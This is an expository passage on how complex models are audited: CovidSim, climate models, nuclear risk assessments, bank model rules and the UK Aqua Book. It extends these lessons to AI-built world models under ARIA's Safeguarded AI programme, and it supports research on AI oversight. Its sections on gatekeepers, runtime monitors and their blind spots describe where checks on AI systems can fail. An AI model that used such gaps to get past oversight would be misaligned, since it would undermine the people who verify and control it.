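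CovidSim has 940 input parameters, far too many for an auditor to trace to their sources. In *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) varied the inputs and identified 19 that affected the results most, so an epidemiologist can begin with those. Uncertainty in the 19 inputs could be up to 300 per cent larger in the output.

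This is sensitivity analysis, as with the generator's prior, but applied to many inputs at once. Changing one input at a time is easy but misses combinations, so analysts prefer to vary all of them together and then divide up the variation in the output. The first-order Sobol index of an input *X*ᵢ is its share of that variation:

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(\operatorname{E}[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

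Here *Y* is the output. To find the numerator, the analyst holds *X*ᵢ at one value, averages the output over all the other inputs, and measures how much this average varies as *X*ᵢ changes. *VECMAtk* (2020) applies the method to six inputs of another coronavirus simulator, set up for the London borough of Brent. For the first twenty days, every input except the recovery period of the more seriously ill had a significant effect on the number of deaths.

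Consider the index for an invented model, *Y* = 4*A* + 2*B* + *C*, whose three inputs are independent and equally uncertain. Their contributions to the variance are in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1, so *A* accounts for 76 per cent, *B* for 19 and *C* for 5. An auditor with time for only one input should investigate *A*. But if the builder had given *A* a quarter of its true standard deviation, its contribution would fall from 16 to 1. *B* would then account for 67 per cent, and the auditor would investigate *B* instead.

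The ranking is reliable only if the ranges are, and the ranges usually come from the builder. Report 9 tried values of R0 from 2.0 to 2.6, so no analysis within that range could have tested 3.5. A language model would probably make this problem worse, because Hobor and colleagues found that the ranges language models state tend to be far too narrow. If an AI builder were overconfident about a parameter, that parameter would rank lower in the audit.

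Computing power also limits these audits. A common method needs about *N*(*d* + 2) runs for *d* inputs, with *N* often 1,000 or more. With *N* at 1,000, analyzing all 940 of CovidSim's inputs would take 942,000 runs, while analyzing 19 of them would take 21,000. Analysts therefore screen the inputs first, and they can mistakenly remove an important one before the detailed analysis.

Sensitivity analysis can also miss a coding error if the error reduces the faulty part's effect on the results. The Michigan epidemic model with the one-letter mistake, for instance, took the people losing immunity from the wrong group, so the rate of immunity loss had very little effect. The analysis would probably rank that rate as unimportant, and an auditor who read the influential parts first would reach the faulty line last.

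In 2020, early in the pandemic, Saltelli and colleagues argued that this kind of study was essential for any model used to predict the effects of policies, according to *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021). Edeling's study appeared in 2021, after the government had made its main decisions.

### Defects in climate models

Global climate models are bigger still, often hundreds of thousands of lines of code, with separate components for the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land. Pipitone and Easterbrook (2012), in *Assessing climate model software quality*, examined three models from anonymous research centres, one of them an ocean model. They counted the errors that developers had already fixed, rather than looking for errors in the code themselves. Their sources were bug-tracking systems and the short messages that programmers write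 when they change the code. They counted any message that contained "bug", "fix", "correction" or "ticket", such as "Fix a stupid bug for time splitting", and any that had a reference number.

They divided each count by the size of the program. The median results for defects within six months of a release, per thousand lines of code, were:

| Software | Fixes in the change messages | Fixed defects in the bug tracker |
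|---|---|---|
| Climate model 1 (ocean only) | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Climate model 2 | 1.17 | 0.07 |
| Climate model 3 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Apache, a web server | 3.59 | 0.76 |
| VTK, a graphics package for scientists | 1.22 | 0.01 |

Published figures for other software ranged from 0.8 failures per thousand lines, for an air-traffic system, to 30. Pipitone and Easterbrook concluded that the climate models seemed to be as good as the comparison projects or better. Their conclusion is fair for Apache but less so for VTK, which had slightly more fixes in its messages than the climate models and the fewest reported defects. The second climate model's rate also changes sixteenfold depending on which record is counted, so at least one record must be a poor guide to the number of errors.

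Shape of Code's *Low defect density implies climate code less, not more, reliable* (2012) accepts the numbers but draws the opposite conclusion, because the easiest way to have few recorded defects is not to look hard for them. Pipitone and Easterbrook acknowledge this problem, noting that an abandoned program could score very well and that climate modellers may ignore defects that don't affect the science. Easterbrook wrote on his blog that the result might be meaningless for "a whole bunch of reasons".

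Testing a climate model is also difficult in principle. Nobody knows the correct climate for 2100, so there is nothing to compare the output with. Every climate model also contains deliberate approximations, and a programming mistake with a smaller effect than theirs may be impossible to detect from the output. Pipitone and Easterbrook cite an experiment in which Les Hatton gave the same data to nine seismic processing programs that were meant to do the same thing, and the results agreed to only one significant digit.

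Climate modellers do read each other's code, though. Easterbrook and a colleague had earlier observed work at the UK Met Office, where a few code owners look after each component and every change must pass review. After a change that shouldn't affect the science, modellers can check that the old and new versions give bit-for-bit identical output. They also compare their results with those of other centres. Over the years, reviewers have probably read much of the model, a few lines at a time.

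One modeller told Pipitone and Easterbrook that the climate has so many ways of moving energy around that the simulated system is "tolerant to the inclusion of bugs". This tolerance is more reassuring for a global average temperature than for a safety proof, which may depend on a rare event that a small bug could make impossible in the model.

### Risk models of nuclear plants

A probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant is the closest human-built equivalent to the world models in guaranteed-safe AI, because engineers use it to calculate the probability of a specified disaster. They estimate how often individual pumps, valves and operators fail, then work out which combinations of failures would damage the reactor core.

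The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first big probabilistic assessment of reactor accidents, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. Two years later it appointed a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978. The reviewers supported the general method but couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and they thought the stated margins of error were far too narrow. They also found it very hard to follow a calculation through the report from start to finish. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The review was useful even though the group didn't recalculate the study.

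Individual US plants now have their own assessments, which outside specialists review against an industry standard. A team usually spends about a week at the plant. It needs to examine only enough of each area of the assessment to agree on whether the work meets the standard.

The standard helps reviewers find omissions, which are hard to notice by reading a model. If two backup pumps each fail once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the second pump fails when the first does, perhaps because the same technician serviced both, both fail about once in 1,000. The standard requires assessments to deal with this problem, known as common-cause failure, because people have overlooked it before. A reviewer therefore doesn't have to think of it independently. Reviewers of a model of an unfamiliar environment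 would have no list of past omissions to check.

### Rules for banks

Banks use models to set prices, approve loans and estimate losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or misused. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), this led banks to spend substantial amounts on periodic validation, documentation standards and the organisation of model risk management. Banks complained that supervisors were applying the guidance too rigidly, especially to small banks.

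In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who have the expertise to question a model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing in the organisation to get it changed. The last condition is easy to overlook, but without it an auditor could find a faulty prior and be unable to stop people from using the model.

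The agencies divide validation into assessing the model's concept, comparing its output with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor it. The assessment should cover the main modelling choices, assumptions, data and qualitative judgements. But the agencies accept that for some models it may be more practical to compare results with another model than to evaluate the theory. They also expect banks to validate suppliers' products, while recognising that suppliers may not hand over their code or data. The effort should depend on how much the bank relies on the model, so a model for a large loan portfolio should get more than one for a minor internal forecast.

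The revised guidance is much less binding. The agencies will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with assets above $30 billion. It excludes generative and agentic AI models, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing.

The agencies don't directly address conventional models written by AI agents, such as a regression that predicts loan defaults, but their principles appear to cover such models. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, whoever wrote it, and they confirm in a footnote that the principles still apply to traditional statistical models. The agent itself is excluded. Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, notes that the definition is narrower than in 2011.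 A deterministic simulator like WorldCoder's would probably fall outside it, because the agencies exclude rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

A bank should therefore document the regression's modelling choices even though an agent made them, but the agent may not have recorded its reasons. In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI in general. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, and non-generative models stay under the April guidance, so an examiner might use the framework for the agent and the April guidance for the regression.

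The OCC's supervisory framework for AI creates no new requirements for banks. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights the framework's point that validating a system once may not be enough if updates or new prompts can change how it behaves. An agent that refits or rewrites a regression every week raises the same problem, even though each weekly version is an ordinary statistical model. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, examiners may also look for records that let a bank reconstruct an AI system's significant actions. The OCC disclosed in a footnote that it had prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the content, but it didn't specify what the human had changed.

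### A rail franchise and the Aqua Book

The UK government's rules came out of an expensive mistake in its 2012 competition for the InterCity West Coast rail franchise, for which civil servants modelled the costs and benefits of the bids. Edmonds recounts in a review of *The Aqua Book* that the government announced a winner and then faced a legal challenge. The modelling turned out to contain mistakes, and the government withdrew its decision. The challenger, Virgin Trains, had lost the competition and had a strong financial reason to contest the result.

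Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, then reviewed how departments checked their models. His review led to *The Aqua Book* (2015), the UK government's guide to producing and checking analysis. The current edition is the Government Analysis Function's *The Aqua Book* (2025). Beeley's *Guidance on producing quality analysis for government* summarises the book's three roles: one person commissions the analysis, another carries it out, and another provides assurance that it is sound. The commissioner must explain the context of the question so that the others understand what could go wrong and how much checking the work needs.

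*The Macpherson Review Progress After 5 Years* (2018), from the Government Actuary's Department, reports that some departments also began to publish lists of their most important models. People outside a department have to know that a model exists before they can ask to examine it. The US agencies likewise describe keeping an inventory of models as common practice among banks.

### How much outsiders read

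None of the outside examiners read a whole model line by line and certified it, which is what the most literal version of a level 3 audit would require. They reproduced results, varied the inputs, counted past errors or sampled the work against a standard. Each method can miss a different kind of error:

| Examination | Method | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Codecheck on CovidSim | Re-run the published code | A bug in that code |
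| Edinburgh on CovidSim | Re-run with other inputs and compare with real deaths | A bug that a higher R0 offsets |
| Edeling and colleagues on CovidSim | Vary the inputs | A missing mechanism, or a true value outside the range tried |
| Pipitone and Easterbrook on climate models | Count recorded fixes | A bug that nobody found |
| Peer review of nuclear risk assessments | Check samples against a standard | An omission that the standard doesn't mention |

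The three groups that examined CovidSim covered more together than any of them did alone, though nobody had planned this. They examined it because the model was famous and its code was public. Most large models aren't famous and don't have public code, and a bank's loan model may be examined only by the bank's own validators.

Most of the thorough reading took place inside the climate centres, where reviewers already knew the component and had to understand only the latest change. The main difference is that outsiders have less time. Codecheck took weeks and the nuclear teams take days, whereas a code owner may spend years on one part of a model.

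### What depends on a human builder

That kind of gradual reading requires a model that changes slowly. An AI system could rewrite a large simulator as readily as AutoStan's agent revised its regression, and reviewers would then have to start again or accept parts they had never seen. A builder could tell the system to make only small changes, but it would then lose much of its speed.

Climate modellers also gain some confidence from comparing models that different centres have built. The centres share textbooks and sometimes code, so their models aren't fully independent, but models built by different AIs may be much less independent. Two companies' language models made nearly the same errors in Zou and Liu's tests of priors. If each wrote a simulator of the same power grid, agreement between the simulators would be weak evidence that either was right.

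The Aqua Book's separation of roles can also disappear. An engineer who asks an AI system for a model, reads its explanation and then uses the forecast is both the commissioner and the only source of assurance. A second AI system could check the model, but it might miss the same errors as the first, and it would have no authority to stop the engineer. In the rail franchise case, a company with money at stake and access to the courts forced the government to look again. Those affected by an AI-built model of a power grid, such as the hospital at the end of the line, might have a similar motive, but they would need access to the model and someone who could interpret it.

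CovidSim's code looked bad, which drew critics' attention to it, although the results held up when others ran it. AI-written models can look tidy even when they don't work, as the Etcd model did, so auditors can't rely on untidy code to show them where to look.

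## Ways to extend auditing to models of whole environments

If auditors can't tell from the look of the code where to start, they could try to examine every part of a model. But even careful auditors would miss some errors in a model of a whole environment, and these would add up quickly.

### The arithmetic of a thousand components

Suppose that auditors examine each component of a world model, and that each one still has a chance *p* of containing a serious error that nobody found. If the errors are independent, the chance that all *n* components are sound is

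$$P(\text{all sound}) = (1-p)^n$$

| Chance of a serious error per component | 10 components | 100 components | 1,000 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.005% | 99.95% | 99.5% | 95% |

If each component has a 1 per cent chance of still containing an error after an audit, ten components are probably all sound, but a thousand almost certainly include at least one error. To be 95 per cent sure that all thousand are sound, auditors would have to reduce the chance of error per component to about 0.005 per cent, or 1 in 20,000. That would take four more rounds of auditing if each round caught 80 per cent of the remaining errors. An 80 per cent catch rate is optimistic, since people in the capture-the-flag experiment were wrong about faulty specifications more often than not. Later rounds would also catch a smaller share of the remaining errors,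 because auditors with similar training tend to miss the same things.

The table is too pessimistic in some ways. A serious error may have no effect on the safety specification. For example, a bad estimate of how fast trees grow back under power lines could ruin a maintenance budget without changing whether a hospital loses power tonight. If only one serious error in twenty affects the specification, the chance that 1,000 components contain no relevant error rises from 0.004 per cent to 61 per cent. Copies also don't add to the number of components, so the model of a grid with a million heat pumps may need only one heat-pump module.

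If one AI system wrote every component, it may have repeated its mistakes across them. In the extreme case, a single misunderstanding affects either every component or none. There is then a 99 per cent chance that all 1,000 are sound and a 1 per cent chance that all are faulty, including those meant to back each other up. The average number of faulty components is ten, the same as if faults were independent. Auditors may also underestimate *p* if they check components against each other, because components that share a mistake will agree.

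The formula also ignores the connections between components. If each of 1,000 components exchanges information with four others, there are 2,000 connections. Even if every component is perfect, a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious mismatch at each connection leaves only a 14 per cent chance that the whole model is sound.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on tools for building and checking world models. Its Safeguarded AI programme began under David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed-safe AI framework, who set out the plan in its programme thesis.

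Dalrymple's (2024) thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. Leading AI models would help experts write the world model and the safety specification, and would search for proofs. Further training would produce a controller that is easy to verify. Dalrymple wrote that the world models "must be audited by teams of humans", in a language people can understand. His final goal was for a real organisation to use such a system, perhaps to balance an electricity grid.

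He also listed what makes a problem suitable for a first demonstration. Scientists should already understand it well, small disturbances shouldn't swamp the predictions, and it should come in a range of sizes, from almost trivial to beyond current methods. The range of sizes would also let auditors practise on a version they can check completely before moving to one they can't.

In 2024 this was a long way off. An August article in the German magazine t3n, *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“*, called the gatekeepers purely hypothetical and noted that formal verification worked only for fairly small systems. In slides for a programme workshop, *Formal and Informal Collaboration*, Lynch (2024) estimated that success within three years would take more than a million lines of code and several new fields' worth of mathematics. ARIA later funded 22 theory projects. In April 2025 it funded nine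 more teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the Oxford projects, SAGEflex, deals with AI agents that coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. Its team planned to write safety specifications and a series of test problems.

The plan changed in November 2025. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a blog post by a mathematician who knows many of the researchers, reported that ARIA had cut all but a few theory teams off from the main project, leaving them free to do what they wanted. The main project would focus on a software core, a general theory of building systems from smaller parts, and some example applications. ARIA's project page now lists seven of the 22 theory projects as closed.

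Eight days after the blog post, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gave Dalrymple's reasons for a second change. He had intended to fund a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. But general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought he would probably not choose any of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could stop the funding call, and they did so shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple decided to broaden the modelling and proof tools instead. He favoured a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that control power grids, water systems and air traffic as a first demonstration.

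A firewall is much easier to model than a power grid because its environment consists largely of messages, and engineers decide which messages are valid. A grid model requires estimates of things like how often storms bring down two lines at once. The new plan could therefore produce useful results sooner, but it would postpone the hardest auditing problem.

Nora Ammann, who had become programme director, published a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She explains that the programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools, and that she no longer expects timely international agreement on gatekeepers. The programme starts with cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027. As AI does more of the proving, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people need to audit these carefully. She asks for tools that show auditors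 edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and let them easily inspect where particular choices came from. The software should also keep abandoned branches and dead ends. With AutoStan's regression, for example, an auditor would have received the six rejected versions along with the final one. These are goals for software the programme is still developing.

Two of Ammann's other plans would change an auditor's job. In 2024, the modelling language itself had to be understandable to people. In the 2026 plan, the software stores models and proofs as structured objects designed for AI agents, and a separate interface makes them readable. If a bug dropped a term from that interface's display, no auditor reading the display would see the term. Ammann also expects that in fields such as epidemiology and climate science, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.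 A consistent model can still be wrong, so people in those fields would still have to judge whether the model matches the real world.

### Small modules with stated interfaces

Builders could divide a world model into modules and state what each one assumes about the others and what it promises in return. For an electricity network, three of the interfaces might look like this:

| Module | Assumes | Promises |
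|---|---|---|
| Weather | The climate resembles the past 30 years | Gusts exceed 120 km/h on at most one day a year |
| Power lines | Gusts stay below 120 km/h | At most two lines fail in the same hour |
| Hospital generator | Fuel arrives within 48 hours | It starts within 30 seconds, 99 times out of 100 |

An engineer can audit the power-line module without reading any weather code, and a meteorologist can work on the weather module at the same time. If an AI system later rewrites the weather module, the engineer doesn't have to repeat the audit as long as the module's guarantees stay the same. This would largely solve the problem of models changing faster than people can reread them.

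Software can join modules by merging the parts they share. *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025) describes this for diagrams of quantities and the flows between them, using a construction that mathematicians call a pushout. The merge makes both modules use the same variable, but people have to check that both define it the same way. If `wind` is an hourly average in the weather module and the strongest gust in the power-line module, the combined model will run without an error and underestimate storm damage.

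Assumptions can also depend on each other circularly. The power-line module might assume that engineers can reset lines remotely over the mobile network, while the mobile network module might assume that mains power returns before the batteries in its masts run out. Each assumption is reasonable while the other holds. A long power cut would break both, even if a competent auditor had approved each module. Somebody has to check the assumptions together, though they may fall under different experts' fields.

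Where the assumptions don't form a circle, there is a simple way to combine the risks. If δᵢ is the chance that module *i* breaks its promise while its assumptions hold, then

$$P(\text{any promise fails}) \le \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_n$$

This is true even if the failures are related, because if a thousand modules each have a 0.005 per cent chance of failing, the chance that any of them fails is at most 5 per cent. However, the target from the table requires the written promises to cover every way in which the modules affect one another. In OneLife's model of the game Crafter, for instance, the assumption that quantities change independently wasn't in any individual rule.

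Combining full safety proofs is harder. In 2024, Dalrymple listed as an open question whether researchers could combine proofs for a system's components into a proof for the whole system. Ammann's 2026 plan includes a library of results about what carries over when systems are combined. Her reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers, who both hold ARIA grants, that uses this sort of reasoning about assumptions to combine stability proofs of a particular kind.

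The best practical evidence for modules comes from software. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers used formally verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system. According to Ammann, these withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter, but proof effort had historically scaled poorly with system size. The engineers could choose the interfaces between components because they designed them, whereas someone modelling an environment has to discover interfaces such as the one between the wind and a power line.

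### Diagrams and restricted languages

Another option is a modelling language in which some mistakes are impossible to write. CatColab, from the Topos Institute, is a web tool for building scientific models in such languages, often as diagrams. It is based on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine. *CatColab* (Patterson, 2024) announced it as open-source software with a working demo, and *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) mentions a demonstration to the programme's researchers the following August. *ACT for modeling* describes it as a tool for scientists in general. The larger ambition, described in *Category-theoretic systems theory* (Corfield, 2025), is to let many people combine their world models with as much automation as is compatible with finding the truth.

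A restricted language could have prevented both coding errors in the student epidemic model. A Petri net, one of the notations that Ammann wants the tools to support, represents the groups as circles and the movements between them as arrows. Anyone who moves from one circle to another is automatically removed from the first, so the population can't grow by mistake. Under the usual rule for such diagrams, the rate of a movement depends on the number of people in the circle it starts from. The loss of immunity therefore can't depend on the wrong group unless somebody draws the arrow from the wrong circle, which an epidemiologist who doesn't read code could notice.

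Diagrams can also reduce the amount to read. Suppose the epidemic model has three groups and three flows, and a modeller divides the population into five age bands, with four flows for people growing older. The full model has 15 groups and 27 flows. If software builds it by combining two small diagrams, an auditor can check one diagram with three groups and three flows, and another with five groups and four flows. *Compositional System Dynamics* discusses models with this kind of subdivision. But infections also pass between age bands, and modelling this takes up to 25 contact rates that neither small diagram contains. Errors in a combined model may well be concentrated in numbers like these.

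The restrictions can make a model less accurate, as the Automatic Statistician's small set of formulas did for its predictions on some series. A diagram also usually leaves out the priors and fitted values. A format that looks clearer may not help people find mistakes, since the decision trees in the capture-the-flag experiment brought no clear benefit. To find out whether a tool like CatColab helps auditors, researchers could give one group of experts faulty models as code and another group the same models as diagrams, then count how many faults each group finds.

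People who edit a model together also need to keep track of its versions. Topos Institute's *Structure-aware version control via observational bridge types* (2024) makes this case for modelling teams with different kinds of expertise. Ordinary version control compares lines of text, but Ammann wants the software to compare the structure of the models and, if two changes conflict, to identify the constraint they violate. Suppose one expert splits the recovered group into vaccinated and unvaccinated people while another adds a flow out of the old group. A text comparison might accept both changes because they are on different lines. A structural comparison should report that the new flow starts from a group that no longer exists.

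### Counterexamples from AI assistants

An AI assistant could help auditors who stop at the first plan that works by searching for unwanted plans that also meet the specification. For example, if the specification requires that no hospital go without power for more than a minute, a controller could comply by cutting a hospital's power for 59 seconds every two minutes. An auditor could object to that plan without understanding a formula, and then add a limit on the total time without power.

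An auditor can use a counterexample without trusting the assistant that found it, because anyone can run the case and look at the result. Counterexamples are therefore more helpful than a verdict such as "no problems found". This method still assumes that the assistant searched well, and an empty list of counterexamples doesn't prove that it did. If the assistant and the builder are the same AI model, they may also miss the same problems.

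There is some evidence that pointing things out helps, such as the message about the three-bathroom apartment and the AI agents' discovery of the one-letter error in the Michigan epidemic model.

According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, a summary of an Ars Technica report, a Google DeepMind AI system worked for four weeks on verifying parts of the encryption protocol behind the messaging app Signal. It proved several security properties and found no new weaknesses. DeepMind also tested the system on older versions of Signal with known, long-fixed problems, and it correctly identified the problems and showed that no proof was possible. This makes the clean result on the current version more convincing. People still contributed and reviewed work at key stages, and DeepMind says the method needs more development for large programs. Auditors of a world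 model could run a similar test by keeping old faulty versions and checking whether the assistant finds what was wrong with them.

*visualizing a platform for live world models* proposes an interface in which people work directly with a model's insights, where possible, instead of with artefacts such as its code. This could be pleasant for someone using a forecast, but an auditor would need to trace each insight back to the assumption behind it.

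### Reading a sample

Auditors who can't read everything could choose components at random. If a share *f* of the components is faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one faulty component is approximately

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, use this formula to plan audits of AI research projects, but it applies to components too:

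| Share faulty | Sample for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A small sample is enough to expose a careless builder. If a quarter of the components are faulty, a sample of 17 will almost certainly include a faulty one. The sample must be larger if auditors miss some faults. If 5 per cent of components are faulty and auditors recognise 60 per cent of faults, they will find faults in about 3 per cent of the components they check. The sample needed for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one fault then grows from 45 to 76.

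Sampling is much worse at finding rare errors. If ten of 1,000 components are faulty, auditors need to read about 260 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fault. If only one is faulty, they need to read 950. Sampling therefore saves almost no reading when one bad module can invalidate a safety proof. Auditors also can't use it to show that a builder has reached an error rate of 0.005 per cent, since they would need to check about 60,000 components in a row without finding a fault.

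Auditors can estimate how many errors they miss by having a colleague plant some in the model. Suppose the colleague plants 20 errors, and the auditors find 16 of them along with 12 genuine ones. They have found 80 per cent of the planted errors, so the model probably had about 15 genuine ones, of which about three remain. This estimate assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones. That is doubtful for omissions, because a colleague can't deliberately leave out an effect that nobody on the team has thought of.

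Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors pick some cases because they are important or show warning signs, and choose others at random to get a meaningful failure rate. They recommend reporting the two groups separately. For a world model, a sensitivity analysis could identify the important cases. The random cases would give some protection if the builder's ranges were too narrow and the analysis ranked the wrong components first.

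### Checking the model while it runs

Audits will miss some errors, and software can look for them by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. Both versions of the Safeguarded AI thesis include this kind of monitoring. Dalrymple suggests focusing on the quantities the safety proof relies on, because those show whether the proof still applies.

The busy network gives an idea of how well this could work. Its Poisson model put the chance of 12 or more faults in a day at 0.09 per cent, when the correct figure was 3.9 per cent. Suppose operators run the model for 60 days without letting it control anything, and reject it if any day has 12 or more faults. They would reject this model about 90 per cent of the time, and a correct Poisson model about 5 per cent of the time.

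Monitoring catches mistakes about common events, but a 60-day trial has less than a 1 per cent chance of including a storm that comes once in twenty years. If the model is wrong only about such storms, monitoring may not reveal the mistake until one causes damage. Monitoring also covers only what the sensors measure.

The backup controller that takes over after an alarm needs an audit too. Dalrymple would accept worse performance from it in exchange for stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. But if its proofs rely on the same weather module that underestimates gusts, switching to it won't fix the problem.

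The monitoring software could also do some of the proving. Dalrymple describes a verifier fast enough to check decisions as the system makes them. It could check whether the next action is safe from the present state, which avoids the enormous calculation of proving in advance that the controller is safe in every possible state of the grid. Auditors would still have to trust the model's predictions, and the safety case would have to account for any limits on the verifier's speed. A person couldn't review a decision that has to happen within a second.

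### Examining the people who approved it

An audit of a model doesn't establish whether the people responsible for it understand it, and they may not if an AI system wrote most of it. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing their understanding in "comprehension audits", designed for companies that build advanced AI. They cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, who found that programmers who learned a new software library with AI help were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs than those without it.

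The auditors would learn how the company works, monitor its projects and choose a piece of work to examine. They would prepare without telling the team that did the work, then call the team to a meeting at short notice. The team would spend up to about ninety minutes explaining the design, the code's behaviour, their decisions and the results. They could use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers. At least one team member would have to be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. Nobody would have to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field already understands.

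The grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team has fixed the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit would have its authority to release suspended. Individuals wouldn't face discipline, because people who fear punishment hide problems. Teams could appeal to a review board.

A fictional example in the paper, which the researchers generated with an AI model and edited, shows what an auditor could find in such a meeting. A team has built software that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team's leader says the software ignores any test that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague finds that the software gives unfinished tests the median score of the finished ones, so a version that never completed its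 tests could be promoted. Every change had passed review and the leader had described the general design well, so only the auditor's follow-up question revealed the leader's mistake.

The same mistake could occur in a grid model. If a storm knocked out a wind sensor and the software filled in the median wind speed, the model would record ordinary wind at the height of the storm. A team that believed the software skipped missing readings would have no reason to check for this error.

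To see whether human attention is already declining, Bodkin and colleagues analysed public code from 224 organisations with prominent AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They compared early 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with recent months, counting comments per 1,000 lines of changed code that a person had reviewed.

| Source of the change | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments, early 2024 | Comments, June 2026 |
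|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no sign of AI | 77–78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Ordinary accounts, signs of AI | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.44 |
| Accounts submitting very many changes | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.80 |

Reviewers still looked at most changes from ordinary accounts, but they wrote less than half as many comments per line, partly because changes have become longer. Based on calculations from the paper's figures, the average reviewed change without signs of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell by only about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.1. Changes with signs of AI also received about 1.1 comments. Reviewers therefore seem to give each change slightly less attention than before and spread it over far more code.

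The numbers are an imperfect measure of understanding. A reviewer may understand a change without commenting on it, and the line counts include software-generated files. The method detects AI use only when it leaves traces, so some of the changes in the first row probably involved AI. This code is public, so work inside the leading AI companies may look quite different.

A comprehension audit also wouldn't establish that a model is right. In the paper's other fictional example, an engineer repeats an odd test, gets a normal result and reports only that one, but can't justify excluding the first. The team passes, with recommendations, because the engineer understands what happened and the mistake was one of judgement. By the same standard, a team could pass by clearly explaining why it assumed that power lines fail independently, even if that assumption was wrong. People who know how lines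 fail would need to examine the model as well.

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried comprehension audits in practice and that the grading rules are immature. They propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits, which would take two external auditors about 1,000 hours in total, or roughly 45 hours per audit, and the company's staff about 150 hours. At that rate, auditing the team behind each of 1,000 components would take auditors about 45,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work for one person.
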